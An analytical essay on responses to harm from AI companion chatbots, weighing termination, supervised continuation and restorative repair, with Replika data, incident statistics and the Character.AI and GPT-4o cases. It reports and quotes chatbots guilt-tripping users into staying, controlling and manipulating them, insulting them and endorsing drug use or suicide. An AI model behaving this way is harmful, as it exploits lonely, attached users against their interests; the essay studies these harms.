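# Repairing relationships after an AI system harms a user: what restorative justice can and cannot offer

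## How AI systems harm their users, and what restorative justice is

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship such as friendship or romance. Some users say goodbye before they close the app, as they would to a friend. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants chatted for fifteen minutes with a companion named Jessie and then sent a farewell such as "I'm going to head off now". One group received the reply "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The researchers took this line from their audit of commercial companion apps, five of which produced emotional manipulation in 37% of their replies to a farewell.

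Manipulation here means influencing someone by exploiting emotion, attachment or false belief instead of giving reasons. Jessie's reply exploits the user's guilt by presenting leaving as an injury to Jessie, and it gives no reason to stay. Suppose a lonely user gets this message from a companion she has talked to every night for a year. She stays up past midnight to console it, and later finds out that the app responds to most goodbyes this way. She could delete the app, or the company could keep the companion running but monitor it more closely. A third possibility is that someone owes her an explanation, an apology and a change to the software, in which case it matters a good deal who owes them.

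### Why people grow attached

AI companion apps, including Replika, Character.AI and Chai, have hundreds of millions of users in total. Their providers, the companies that build or operate them, market them as friends, partners or confidants, and give them avatars, adjustable personalities and a memory of earlier conversations. Users come for emotional support and relief from loneliness, and often find that the apps help. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which companions reduced loneliness and distress. This benefit makes it harder to leave a companion that causes harm, because the user would also lose its support.

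AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that people use for tasks and advice. Users may confide in them even if they aren't marketed as friends. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) traces this kind of attachment to features that assistants share with companion chatbots. An assistant uses "I", expresses preferences and comments on its relation to the user, which can make it seem like a human partner even to someone who knows it isn't one. Stored memory lets conversations build on each other over a long period, and strangers usually become close through repeated contact over time. An assistant also has no fixed role, so a young person may open an AI tutor to learn coding and end up telling it private things in the hope of comfort. The question of what to do after a harm therefore applies to assistants too, although both the farewell research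 and the harm data below come from companion chatbots.

### What goes wrong: the Replika data

Conversations with an AI companion are private, which makes harm hard to study at scale. Zhang and colleagues therefore studied screenshots of chats that Replika users had posted on r/replika, a Reddit forum. The company Luka launched Replika in 2017, and by 2023 it had over 10 million users. The researchers downloaded posts from March 2017 to March 2023 and used software to extract the text from the images. This gave them 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users, along with the posts in which those users commented on them. Two researchers read 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts and identified 13 harmful behaviours in six categories. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then sorted the remaining 33,390. In total, 10,371 excerpts (29.3%) were classified as harmful.

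| Category | Share of harmful cases | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Unwanted sexual advances (16.3% on their own), simulated violence, encouragement of crime |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard for the user's feelings, control, manipulation, infidelity |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 18.7% | False claims about the world or about the chatbot itself |
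| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Insults to the user, prejudice against groups |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Encouraging or making light of drug use, self-harm or suicide |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Spying on the user, or hints of it |

Jessie's plea would fall under relational transgression, somewhere between control and manipulation. Zhang and colleagues define this category as a breach of the spoken or unspoken rules of a relationship. The most common form is disregard, which accounts for 13.2% of all harmful cases. When one user wrote that their daughter had been bullied, Replika's next message was about it being Monday. Control (6.2%) includes lines such as "I'll do anything to make you stay with me". Manipulation (3.5%) includes pressuring users to buy virtual outfits and acting jealous when they mention human relationships. Infidelity (3%) means the chatbot claims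 a romance with someone else, which has left some users feeling betrayed.

This is better evidence about the kinds of harm than about how often they occur. People post the screenshots they think are worth sharing, and some posters had provoked the app on purpose, for instance by handing it a virtual gun. The count also includes outputs that could have caused harm, even if the user reported none. The automated sorting may have overcounted harm, since human readers found it in 454 of their 2,000 excerpts, about 23%, compared with 29% for the full set. The data end in March 2023, so they describe much older models than the ones people talk to now.

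Zhang and colleagues also classified the chatbot's role in each harmful exchange by who started it and whether the chatbot took part directly or only encouraged the user.

- A *perpetrator* starts the harm and carries it out, as when Replika told a user, unprompted, "You're a failure."
- An *instigator* starts it but leaves the act to the user. In one role-play Replika introduced cocaine, and then played on without comment after the user acted out an overdose.
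- A *facilitator* joins in something the user began. A user wanted to drink heavily, and the reply was "It would be my pleasure to help you."
- An *enabler* approves of what the user began, or lets it pass. One user spoke of jumping from a tall building and got an enthusiastic yes.

The roles are meant to help assign responsibility. In the researchers' scheme, the developers and their organisation are accountable when the AI is a perpetrator. Harm by an instigator may result from the developers' design choices, and harm in the other two roles may result from missing safeguards. In all four cases, then, responsibility falls on people. But the labels come from human wrongdoing, so a reader who takes "perpetrator" literally could easily blame only the chatbot.

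### The model, the character, the provider and the user

When a user complains that "it" hurt her, she could mean the model, the character or the provider, which were distinct in the Jessie experiment. The *model* was GPT-4, the OpenAI system that generated the text. The *character* was Jessie, a name and conversational style that the researchers gave to the model's output. The *provider* is whoever builds or operates the system and can change, restrict or withdraw it. In the experiment, this was the research team, while OpenAI supplied the model.

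The farewell makes the separation clearer. De Freitas and colleagues, not GPT-4, had fixed its wording in advance, and their app delivered it under Jessie's name. A participant who resented the plea would have been angry with Jessie about a sentence the provider had chosen.

In an ordinary conversation the model generates the wording, and responsibility is harder to trace. The provider may have instructed the model to be clingy, rewarded clinginess in training, or failed to notice it. The provider can also separate the character from the model later. It can put a new model under an old character, so that the companion keeps its name but behaves differently, or delete the character while the same model keeps running in other products. Manzini and colleagues stress that human–machine interaction always includes a "third actor", the people or organisations that develop the machine. The harmed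 user mostly sees only the character. The user might care about only one of the possible remedies, which include an apology in Jessie's voice, a change to the model through retraining, and a refund from the company.

### Restorative justice and its neighbours

In restorative justice, those harmed by wrongdoing and those responsible for it decide together how to repair the harm. Its modern form began in the 1970s, when members of Mennonite churches in Ontario, and later in Indiana, experimented with meetings between victims and offenders. It also draws heavily on the traditions of Indigenous peoples in North America and New Zealand. Howard Zehr, an American criminologist who directed the first programme of this kind in the United States, explains restorative justice by contrasting its questions with those of criminal justice. *The Little Book of Restorative Justice* (Zehr and Gohar, 2003)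 gives the criminal justice questions as "What laws have been broken?", "Who did it?" and "What do they deserve?", and the restorative ones as "Who has been hurt?", "What are their needs?" and "Whose obligations are these?"

The criminal-justice questions may not help the user who stayed up past midnight, because the inquiry ends if no law forbids a chatbot from guilt-tripping her. The restorative questions are more useful. The message hurt her, and her needs could well match the four that Zehr and Gohar think courts neglect in victims of crime: information about what happened and why, a chance to tell the story, some return of control, and restitution or another form of vindication. For example, she might want to know whether someone designed the plea to keep her online or whether the model produced it by accident. It is harder to say who is obliged to tell her.

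Zehr and Gohar write that restorative justice sometimes leads to forgiveness and reconciliation, but that nobody should press a victim towards them. It differs from mediation between two parties who share the blame, because the wrongdoer must admit some responsibility before a meeting goes ahead, and the victim must be free to refuse. Zehr and Gohar expect it to reduce recidivism (reoffending after a sanction or programme), but as a by-product rather than its purpose. They advise great caution in cases of domestic violence. This warning has some bearing on AI companions, because Zhang and colleagues compare severe relational transgressions to psychological abuse.

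People disagree about which practices count as restorative. A handbook summarised by the US Office of Justice Programs requires the victim and offender to take an active part together in resolving the matter, generally with a facilitator's help, and defines a restorative outcome as the agreement they reach. By that standard, a refund that a company sends to every affected account is only compensation, because no user helped decide it. Zehr and Gohar place practices on a continuum, and they count help for victims as at least partly restorative even when nobody has caught the offender. On their looser definition, a harmed user could get something of value even if Jessie cannot fill the offender's role that the stricter one requires.

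Two other traditions compete with restorative justice. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), which deals with AI incidents, describes punitive justice as holding wrongdoers to account through proportional punishment, such as prison, fines or other legal sanctions. It is the dominant model in most legal systems. Transformative justice addresses the structural conditions that made the harm possible. The University of British Columbia's guide *Restorative Justice and Transformative Justice* adds two questions to the restorative ones: what social, economic or cultural context promoted the behaviour, and what has to change to prevent it from happening again.

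For the guilt appeal, a punitive response might fine the provider, while a restorative one would have the provider answer to the user. A transformative response would examine the business model, in which advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases all reward longer sessions. These categories overlap. Zehr once treated restoration and retribution as opposites, but he had dropped that view by the time he wrote his book with Gohar.

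Restorative justice takes several forms, which differ mainly in who attends. UNODC's *Overview of restorative justice processes*, teaching material from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, describes these:

- In *victim-offender mediation*, a trained third party brings the two together to discuss the offence and how to make up for it.
- A *restorative conference* adds relatives, friends and other supporters, with a facilitator who prepares both sides and guides them towards an agreement on repair.
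- In a *circle*, members of the community join in, and everyone passes round an object that gives its holder the right to speak without interruption.
- A *community panel* puts a young or low-level offender before local representatives, who decide how the offender should make amends.
- *Surrogate programmes* let a representative stand in for a victim who does not want to attend, or let offenders meet the victims of other people's crimes.

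### Three responses

Few authors have made a full case for applying any of the three responses below to AI companions, so the case for each draws on several sources, some of which are about other systems or human offenders.

*Termination* means ending the relationship, either because the user leaves or because the provider or a regulator withdraws the feature, model or service. It aims to stop the harm by removing the contact through which it happens.

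*Supervised continuation* lets the user and the system keep interacting under restrictions and external monitoring. Zhang and colleagues recommend parts of this approach, such as software that detects harmful exchanges as they happen and a way to pass high-risk conversations to a human moderator or therapist.

*Repair* means acknowledging the harm, taking responsibility for it, making amends to the user and changing what caused it. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Wong and Rieder (2025) argue that moral repair should follow algorithmic harm because shutting down a harmful system does not fully address its lasting effects.

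A provider can combine the three responses. It could terminate one feature, the farewell pleas, put the companion under outside review for six months, and meet the users who complained to explain and compensate. A user who leaves for good may still want the explanation. Restorative practice among people already allows for this, and Zehr and Gohar describe cases in which letters, videos or a go-between replace a meeting.

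## What has followed when AI systems harmed people

After an AI system harms someone, the most common response is a public statement by the party responsible, which Xiao and colleagues found in 51% of the 1,060 AI incidents they examined. Compensation followed in 6%, and discontinuation of the product or feature in 4%. The incidents involve all kinds of AI, including facial recognition and self-driving cars, so the figures give only a general picture. The disputes over Character.AI and OpenAI's ChatGPT are closer to the case of the user who stayed up past midnight, because they concern chatbots that people confide in.

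### The record of 1,060 incidents

The incidents come from the AIAAIC repository, a public database of AI harms that volunteers maintain, mainly from news reports. Xiao and colleagues used every complete entry from before December 2024, and three researchers recorded what people did after each incident. In 671 incidents, someone took a step with a tangible outcome, such as a refund, a redesign or an investigation with real consequences. In the other 389 (37%), there were only statements and inconclusive inquiries, or no response at all.

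The researchers derived ten types of response from 200 of the 671 incidents and grouped them under four goals. *Acknowledgment* makes the harm visible, and *attribution* establishes who is responsible for it. *Remedy* covers penalties, compensation and the removal of harmful content or products. *Reform* means changing the system or the rules so that the harm doesn't happen again.

GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, then applied this scheme to the full set. It read the summary and linked articles for each incident, listed who had done what, and judged whether each of the ten responses had occurred. Human coders labelled 200 incidents as a check. The model's accuracy against their labels was 87% for the type of response and 79% for who had carried it out.

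| Goal (share of incidents) | Response | Share of incidents | Share in which affected users carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment (54%) | Public outcry | 9.0% | 2.6% |
| | Statement by the responsible party | 51.0% | none |
| Attribution (47%) | Investigation | 33.7% | 0.1% |
| | Start of legal action | 16.6% | 7.9% |
| Remedy (25%) | Fines, criminal charges or dismissals | 10.8% | none |
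| | Compensation | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| | Removal of content or product recall | 11.4% | none |
| Reform (20%) | Change to the AI's design | 10.6% | none |
| | Discontinuation | 4.4% | none |
| | Change in law or policy | 7.5% | none |

The 51% includes denials and justifications, so the share of incidents with an actual apology must be lower, perhaps much lower. When Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash involving its autonomous driving system, it released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. That counts as a statement, and so does Air Canada's acknowledgment that its chatbot had misinformed a customer.

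Affected users were mostly involved at the start of the process. They protested publicly in 2.6% of incidents and sued in 7.9%, but the count includes no recall, redesign, shutdown or policy change that they carried out. Compensation is the only response that gives harmed people something material, and Xiao and colleagues found that companies or lawyers usually decided whether to pay it and how much. This may slightly understate the users' role, since a plaintiff who accepts a settlement has agreed to it. Still, very little in this record counts as restorative justice if that requires the victim and the wrongdoer to resolve the matter together.

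The ten responses don't correspond exactly to termination, supervised continuation and repair. Discontinuation is termination by the provider, and it was the rarest response. Microsoft shut down Tay, an early chatbot, only after several attempts to stop its offensive output had failed. The figures don't capture termination by users, because users who simply leave don't make the news. Repair requires acknowledgment, responsibility, amends and change together. The published figures count each response separately, so they don't show how often all four occurred in the same incident. But if amends means compensation, full repair happened in at most about 6% of incidents.

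Supervised continuation has no category of its own. The nearest example is the case against Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. It ended in a $5 billion fine and a 20-year consent order, a settlement with conditions the agency can enforce. Companies changed their designs in about a tenth of incidents, but usually at their own discretion and without outside oversight.

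The model's errors matter most for the rare responses. There were only 65 cases of compensation and 47 of discontinuation, so a few dozen mistakes would change those figures a great deal, while the 541 statements would still come to roughly half of all incidents. The figures for single responses are also safer to cite than the totals for each goal, because the grouping is somewhat arbitrary. In a preprint of the same study, Xiao and colleagues put remedy at 15% and reform at 28%, where the published version has 25% and 20%. The main figures for single responses are the same in both, so removals and recalls were most likely moved from reform to remedy.

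News reports also favour high-profile cases and miss private settlements and changes that companies make quietly, so compensation and redesign may be more common than the table suggests. On the other hand, a harm that no journalist noticed probably drew less of a response than one that made headlines. The data stop in 2024, when many of the lawsuits were still open.

### Character.AI

The lawsuits in the dataset include Megan Garcia's against Character.AI. The platform lets people create characters or chat with existing ones, many of which imitate celebrities or fictional figures. Garcia, who lives in Florida, sued the company for negligence in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became attached to one of its chatbots and died by suicide. Other families then sued, accusing the platform of giving their children sexual content or of encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence.

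Early in 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle five of the cases, including Garcia's. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reprinted CNN report, mentions no terms. In a negligence suit, the plaintiff asks a court to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care and, if it didn't, to order damages. A settlement usually brings the family money but ends the case before a court has ruled on what the company did. Of the four needs that Zehr and Gohar describe in victims, a settlement most easily meets the need for restitution. Whether the families also learned what had happened and why would depend on what Character.AI agreed to tell them.

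Meanwhile, in 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots and let them create only one-off stories or videos. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, quotes the company as calling these "extraordinary steps" and "the right thing to do". Character.AI chose to end its main feature for minors under pressure from lawsuits and from Senate Democrats looking into its safety practices. The block applied to every minor, including those whom no chatbot had harmed and who may have grieved for a companion.

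Character.AI continued to let adults chat. It added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources, and in 2026 it announced stronger monitoring of conversations. This is close to supervised continuation, but the company did the supervising itself.

On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies, the company behind the app, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure in which a company deals with its debts under court supervision and may sell its assets. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed its troubles on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company planned to wind the platform down if no sale went through.

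The bankruptcy affected anyone with an open claim, because Chapter 11 normally pauses lawsuits against the company and the people suing it join its other creditors in seeking payment. According to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company also wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. In such a sale, the buyer takes the product without the seller's old liabilities, and people with claims have to seek payment from the proceeds.

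Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the first bid for the platform, offering $10 million before the auction. Rijo (2026) examined the contract the bidder signed on 16 November in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The deal depended on a court order finding that the buyer had no liability for "any user interactions" from before the sale closed, and letting users' chats and account data move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's promises in the contract about privacy consents and age checks lapsed at closing.

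Suppose the lonely user's companion had been a Character.AI character. Under these terms, she could open the app in January and find the same character and their saved conversations, but the company now running it would owe her nothing for what the character had said to her before.

She would also struggle to find anyone able to explain it. Both founders had gone back to Google, and Karandeep Anand, the chief executive who came in to improve the company's reputation on safety, had left for Disney in September. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the attorneys general who opposed the sale pointed out that the contract required the buyer to hire only one employee, the company's top lawyer. A claimant can still receive money after a company breaks up like this, but an admission of responsibility is much harder to get because it has to come from someone who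 was responsible.

State officials led the opposition. In October, 39 states, Washington, D.C., and the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court on selling user data. Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer the data. The judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a summary of press coverage. In late November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale itself. The sale included private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, along with location-related data and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*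 (Hong, 2026). Children had talked about self-harm and suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists.

The attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and could pass the chats on to a new owner. They also quoted the company's privacy policy: "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The states asked the court to reject both the terms and the bidder. At a minimum, they wanted any sale to leave out children's chats and other sensitive data, and to include conditions protecting users.

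Individual users could also object, at least in principle. Under the timetable the company posted on 5 November, they had until 18 November to file a written objection with the court in Wilmington, Delaware, following the bankruptcy rules, and to serve copies on several sets of lawyers. The signed contract became public two days before that deadline.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December. The company's notice, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), values the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay another $20 million, mostly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. According to the notice, no accounts or data of users under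 18 will go to the buyer. That meets part of the states' minimum demand but leaves open what will happen to those records, which are also evidence for families trying to find out what a chatbot told their child. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

Adults' data will move with the platform, so that they can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories "without interruption". This is reasonable, because a chat history, though sensitive, is also the record of the relationship, and a user who wants to keep her companion may care about it more than anything else in the account. Another user might want every word deleted before a stranger owns it. She would have particular reason to worry about this buyer, since Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer confidential. A process that asked both users could have given each what she wanted,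 but the contract called for a single order for everyone.

### OpenAI

The disputes over ChatGPT, an AI assistant, are at an earlier stage. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports their central allegation, that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

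OpenAI has replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. ChatGPT remains available, with safeguards that the company chose. Those safeguards may well protect future users, but they don't resolve the private plaintiffs' demand that a court hold OpenAI responsible for harm that they say has already happened.

The state suits could have more effect than the private ones. Xiao and colleagues found that cases were far more likely to lead to concrete consequences when regulators brought them, and that public authorities imposed nearly all the penalties in their data. Fines generally go to public bodies, so the study counts them separately from compensation, though states can also seek money for consumers. But a case about what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT's safety may not establish what the chatbot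 did to a particular person.

The FTC is also investigating. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, another AI developer, over possible violations of consumer protection law. It had opened the inquiry that summer and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to a CBS News report, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Such documents might show whether a harmful pattern came from a design decision, a missing safeguard or an accident, which many harmed users would want to know. But the companies have to give the documents to the agency, and users would learn what they contain only if the FTC published them or relied on them in a case. If the inquiry ended in a consent order, as the Facebook case did, OpenAI would have to operate under outside supervision, on terms it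 had negotiated with the agency.

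## The case for ending the relationship

Lawsuits and agency inquiries take years, but the user who stayed up past midnight could delete the app tonight. Several groups of critics give her reasons to do so. They mostly write about AI companionship in general, and none of them makes the full case for a user whom a chatbot has already harmed.

### Why leave

Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT, argues that nobody is on the other side of the relationship. In After Babel's *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, she writes that a machine "has no stake in the conversation" when you tell it your troubles. She says it risks nothing, has no commitment, and doesn't care whether you cook dinner or commit suicide when you turn away. In *A 14-Year-Old Boy Killed Himself to Get Closer to a Chatbot*, Turkle and Pataranutaporn apply this argument to the death of Sewell Setzer. They call a chatbot's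 emotion "a performance of emotion" and warn that believing it can care is dangerous. Turkle goes further in her new book. Cooperman (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy*, quotes her view that "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception".

If Turkle is right, many of the usual reasons for staying with someone who has hurt you disappear. A human partner might feel remorse, change because you stayed, or suffer if you left. On this view, Jessie's "Please don't leave, I need you!" describes a need that doesn't exist, so the user wrongs nobody by closing the app. But being free to leave doesn't give the user a reason to leave, just as people don't stop reading a novel because it doesn't need them.

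The provider's commercial interests are one reason to end the relationship. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, uses the phrase "affection as a service" for an industry whose business models depend on imitating human relationships and cultivating attachment. His own proposal, to keep undisclosed advertising out of these conversations, is much milder than termination. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, list commercial incentives and training for engagement among the likely causes of harm, and note that the developers of XiaoIce, a Chinese companion, explicitly optimised it for engagement. A user who stays in the hope of better treatment therefore depends on a company that may earn more if the treatment doesn't improve.

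People also commonly advise a friend to leave a manipulative partner instead of negotiating with him, because manipulation distorts the judgment she would need to negotiate. The comparison with chatbots has some support. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) cites research in which companion users reported anxiety, guilt and continued use despite distress, much as people do in dysfunctional relationships. The comparison is weaker in other respects. A chatbot can't follow the user home, which removes one urgent reason for leaving a violent partner. It is also much easier to replace, so a user who deletes Jessie could have a similar character on another app within a day.

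Some evidence suggests that staying may harm users even without a specific incident. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study in which researchers at Aalto University in Finland compared Reddit posts by Replika users with those of other groups. The Replika users' posts contained more signals of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but lonely people may be more likely to download Replika. An experiment can better separate cause from effect, and *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports one by the research network CESifo. It tracked more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier, even when they feel better about the conversation itself. This conflicts with the earlier studies in which companions reduced loneliness, and neither the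 Aalto study nor the CESifo experiment looked specifically at users whom a companion had harmed.

The strictest position concerns children. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that assesses media and technology for families, tested Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other AI companions with experts from Stanford's medical school. Its *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) concludes that these companions pose "unacceptable risks" and that nobody under 18 should use them. The organisation also wrote in Tech Policy Press that "these products are not safe for kids. Period." In January 2026, it advised parents against AI toys for children aged 5 and under, and urged extreme caution for those aged 6 to 12 (Common Sense Media, 2026).

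This is an argument for never starting such a relationship, so it is strongest for a child who hasn't started one. But a 15-year-old who has confided in a character for a year has something to lose. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, several users described the change as "absolute hell", according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who still consider the ban necessary.

### Four kinds of ending

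The arguments so far concern a user deciding for herself. Providers and regulators also end these relationships, and the burdens then fall on different people.

| Ending | Who decides | What the user loses | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user leaves | The user | The companion and its support | The user, who has judged it worth paying |
| The provider withdraws a feature | The provider, sometimes under pressure from a regulator | Part of the relationship, while the character remains | Everyone who used the feature, harmed or not |
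| The provider retires a model | The provider | The manner and personality that came from that model | Everyone attached to it, including people who used it for work |
| The service closes | The provider, a regulator or a court | The character, and sometimes every record of it | All users at once |

How much users lose when a relationship ends also depends on what the provider removes. If a company deleted only its AI companion's guilt-tripping farewells, users would lose very little. Deleting the whole character would also take the companion away from people who had never had a bad experience with it. Turkle's argument that the machine has no stake in the relationship doesn't justify this, because those users have a stake in it.

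### Grief after Replika and GPT-4o

The main objection to termination is that it can itself injure people, and a good deal of evidence now supports this. In February 2023 Luka abruptly removed erotic role-play from Replika, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom took it as a romantic rejection. Users called their companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized", and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study that found depression and traumatic reactions among them.

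There was a case for removing the feature, since many of the harmful Replika exchanges that Zhang and colleagues found were unwanted sexual advances. But the update also removed it for adults who had paid for it.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by De Freitas, who also led the research on farewells, and his colleagues. They measured how users reacted to two updates: Replika's removal of erotic role-play, and the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, which reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less inclined to flatter. They collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two chatbots and compared the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after. They classified each post by its tone and main emotion, and by whether it expressed loss or mentioned mental health.

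The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness and anger over a loss also became more common, and users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed the loss of an attachment also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope".

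The timing makes it hard to doubt that the updates caused distress, but it is much less clear how many users felt it. Redditors are more likely than most users to be heavy users, as De Freitas acknowledges, and people angry about an update are more likely to post than people who are content with it. The percentages describe posts, and a post's wording is not enough to diagnose the person who wrote it. A 30-day window also can't show whether people recovered by the summer.

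GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI removed it on 7 August 2025 when GPT-5 arrived, restored it after users protested, and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University, examines the first removal through posts from the #Keep4o protest (1,482 of them, according to The Decoder). In the paper, one user mourns "Hugh", her name for ChatGPT, and wishes she had had the chance to say goodbye. Another writes "This feels cruel, Sam", addressing OpenAI's chief executive.

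*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the same protest until the end of March 2026, using a language model to classify 61,846 original posts from X. Of the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count under two reasons. Only 2.3% of all the posts with usable content were mainly about alternatives.

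Anyone who posts under #keep4o already wants to keep GPT-4o, so these figures describe the protesters and are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general. The 6,270 accounts posted almost ten times each on average. Their reasons are still useful, because some complaints concern how OpenAI made the decision, and a better procedure could have met them. Notice alone evidently wasn't enough, since Wu found the most posts around the retirement that OpenAI had announced in advance. The notice may even have helped the protest by giving users time to organise.

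OpenAI could describe replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 as a correction. It had withdrawn an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because the answers were too flattering, and it listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. But during the GPT-5 launch demonstration, it also asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy, which is unlikely to have helped the users who would soon grieve for it.

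### The Chinese closures of July 2026

The largest recent case is China, whose first rule on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, the rule bars providers from designing services that induce emotional dependence or emotionally manipulating users into decisions that harm their interests. Providers also may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

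The rule does not ban companions for adults, but ByteDance and Alibaba closed the features that let users build their own characters in Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps. Tencent had already done the same in Yuanbao. The Star's *Beijing edict leaves Chinese with virtual lovers heartbroken* (2026), a Bloomberg report, attributes the decision partly to the burden of overseeing how people used the characters. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the software company 360 Security Technology, said that such companions were high-risk and made little money. This complicates the argument about profit, because a specialist companion app makes its money from attachment, while a company with a huge general-purpose assistant may find it cheaper to drop attached users than to look after them.

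The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone* compares how Alibaba and ByteDance shut down their AI companions. Alibaba disabled user-built characters on 10 July and told users they would lose their conversations at shutdown. ByteDance stopped Doubao's characters on 15 July but kept the chats readable until 15 October so that users could screenshot or export them. It also directed users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes this as a chance to migrate characters, but The Next Web found no way to transfer a character's accumulated memory. Doubao had 382 million monthly users, and neither company has published how many of its users had companions.

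Reporters found users in great distress. Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old student who had exchanged 280,000 messages with her Doubao boyfriend, told Bloomberg, "I really felt like I couldn't go on living." Li Linlin cried for days and never got to say goodbye, according to Fu's (2026) Associated Press report, *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*. Some parents of small children, however, were relieved.

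Two other users' experiences bear more directly on whether a forced ending frees someone from a harmful attachment. A woman surnamed Chen had modelled a Doubao character on her ex-boyfriend. Sixth Tone describes her use as an addiction that made her cling harder to the past. When the character disappeared, she joined a rights-protection group, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid another platform for a new version of him. By contrast, Lumi Yu, a 21-year-old student, told Bloomberg that she no longer wanted to invest her emotions in any AI tool and planned to take up hobbies, because "the withdrawal process is just too painful".

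A few interviews can't show which reaction is more common. If Chen's is more common, closing the big services may achieve little, particularly since Just Security reports that smaller apps kept running after the large ones shut down their features.

### Would a better ending avoid the harm?

A defender of termination can accept all this evidence and still recommend leaving. Most of the people it describes lost a companion they wanted to keep, often suddenly, so their grief doesn't tell us much about a user who wants to leave because she has found out that her companion was manipulating her. Grief is also a poor measure of whether a relationship was good for someone, since people who give up cigarettes feel awful too. And if much of the injury comes from how a relationship ends, providers can improve the way it ends.

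Poonsiriwong and colleagues collected 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums about chatbots and AI relationships, used a language model to find 86,551 that might discuss an ending, and closely analysed roughly 800. Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company's technology. When an update changed the companion's behaviour, they often believed that the "real" companion was still intact behind the new restrictions, and repeatedly tried to recover it. One user kept feeding old conversations into new chats and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". Users who considered the loss final were more likely to reflect on it and move on.

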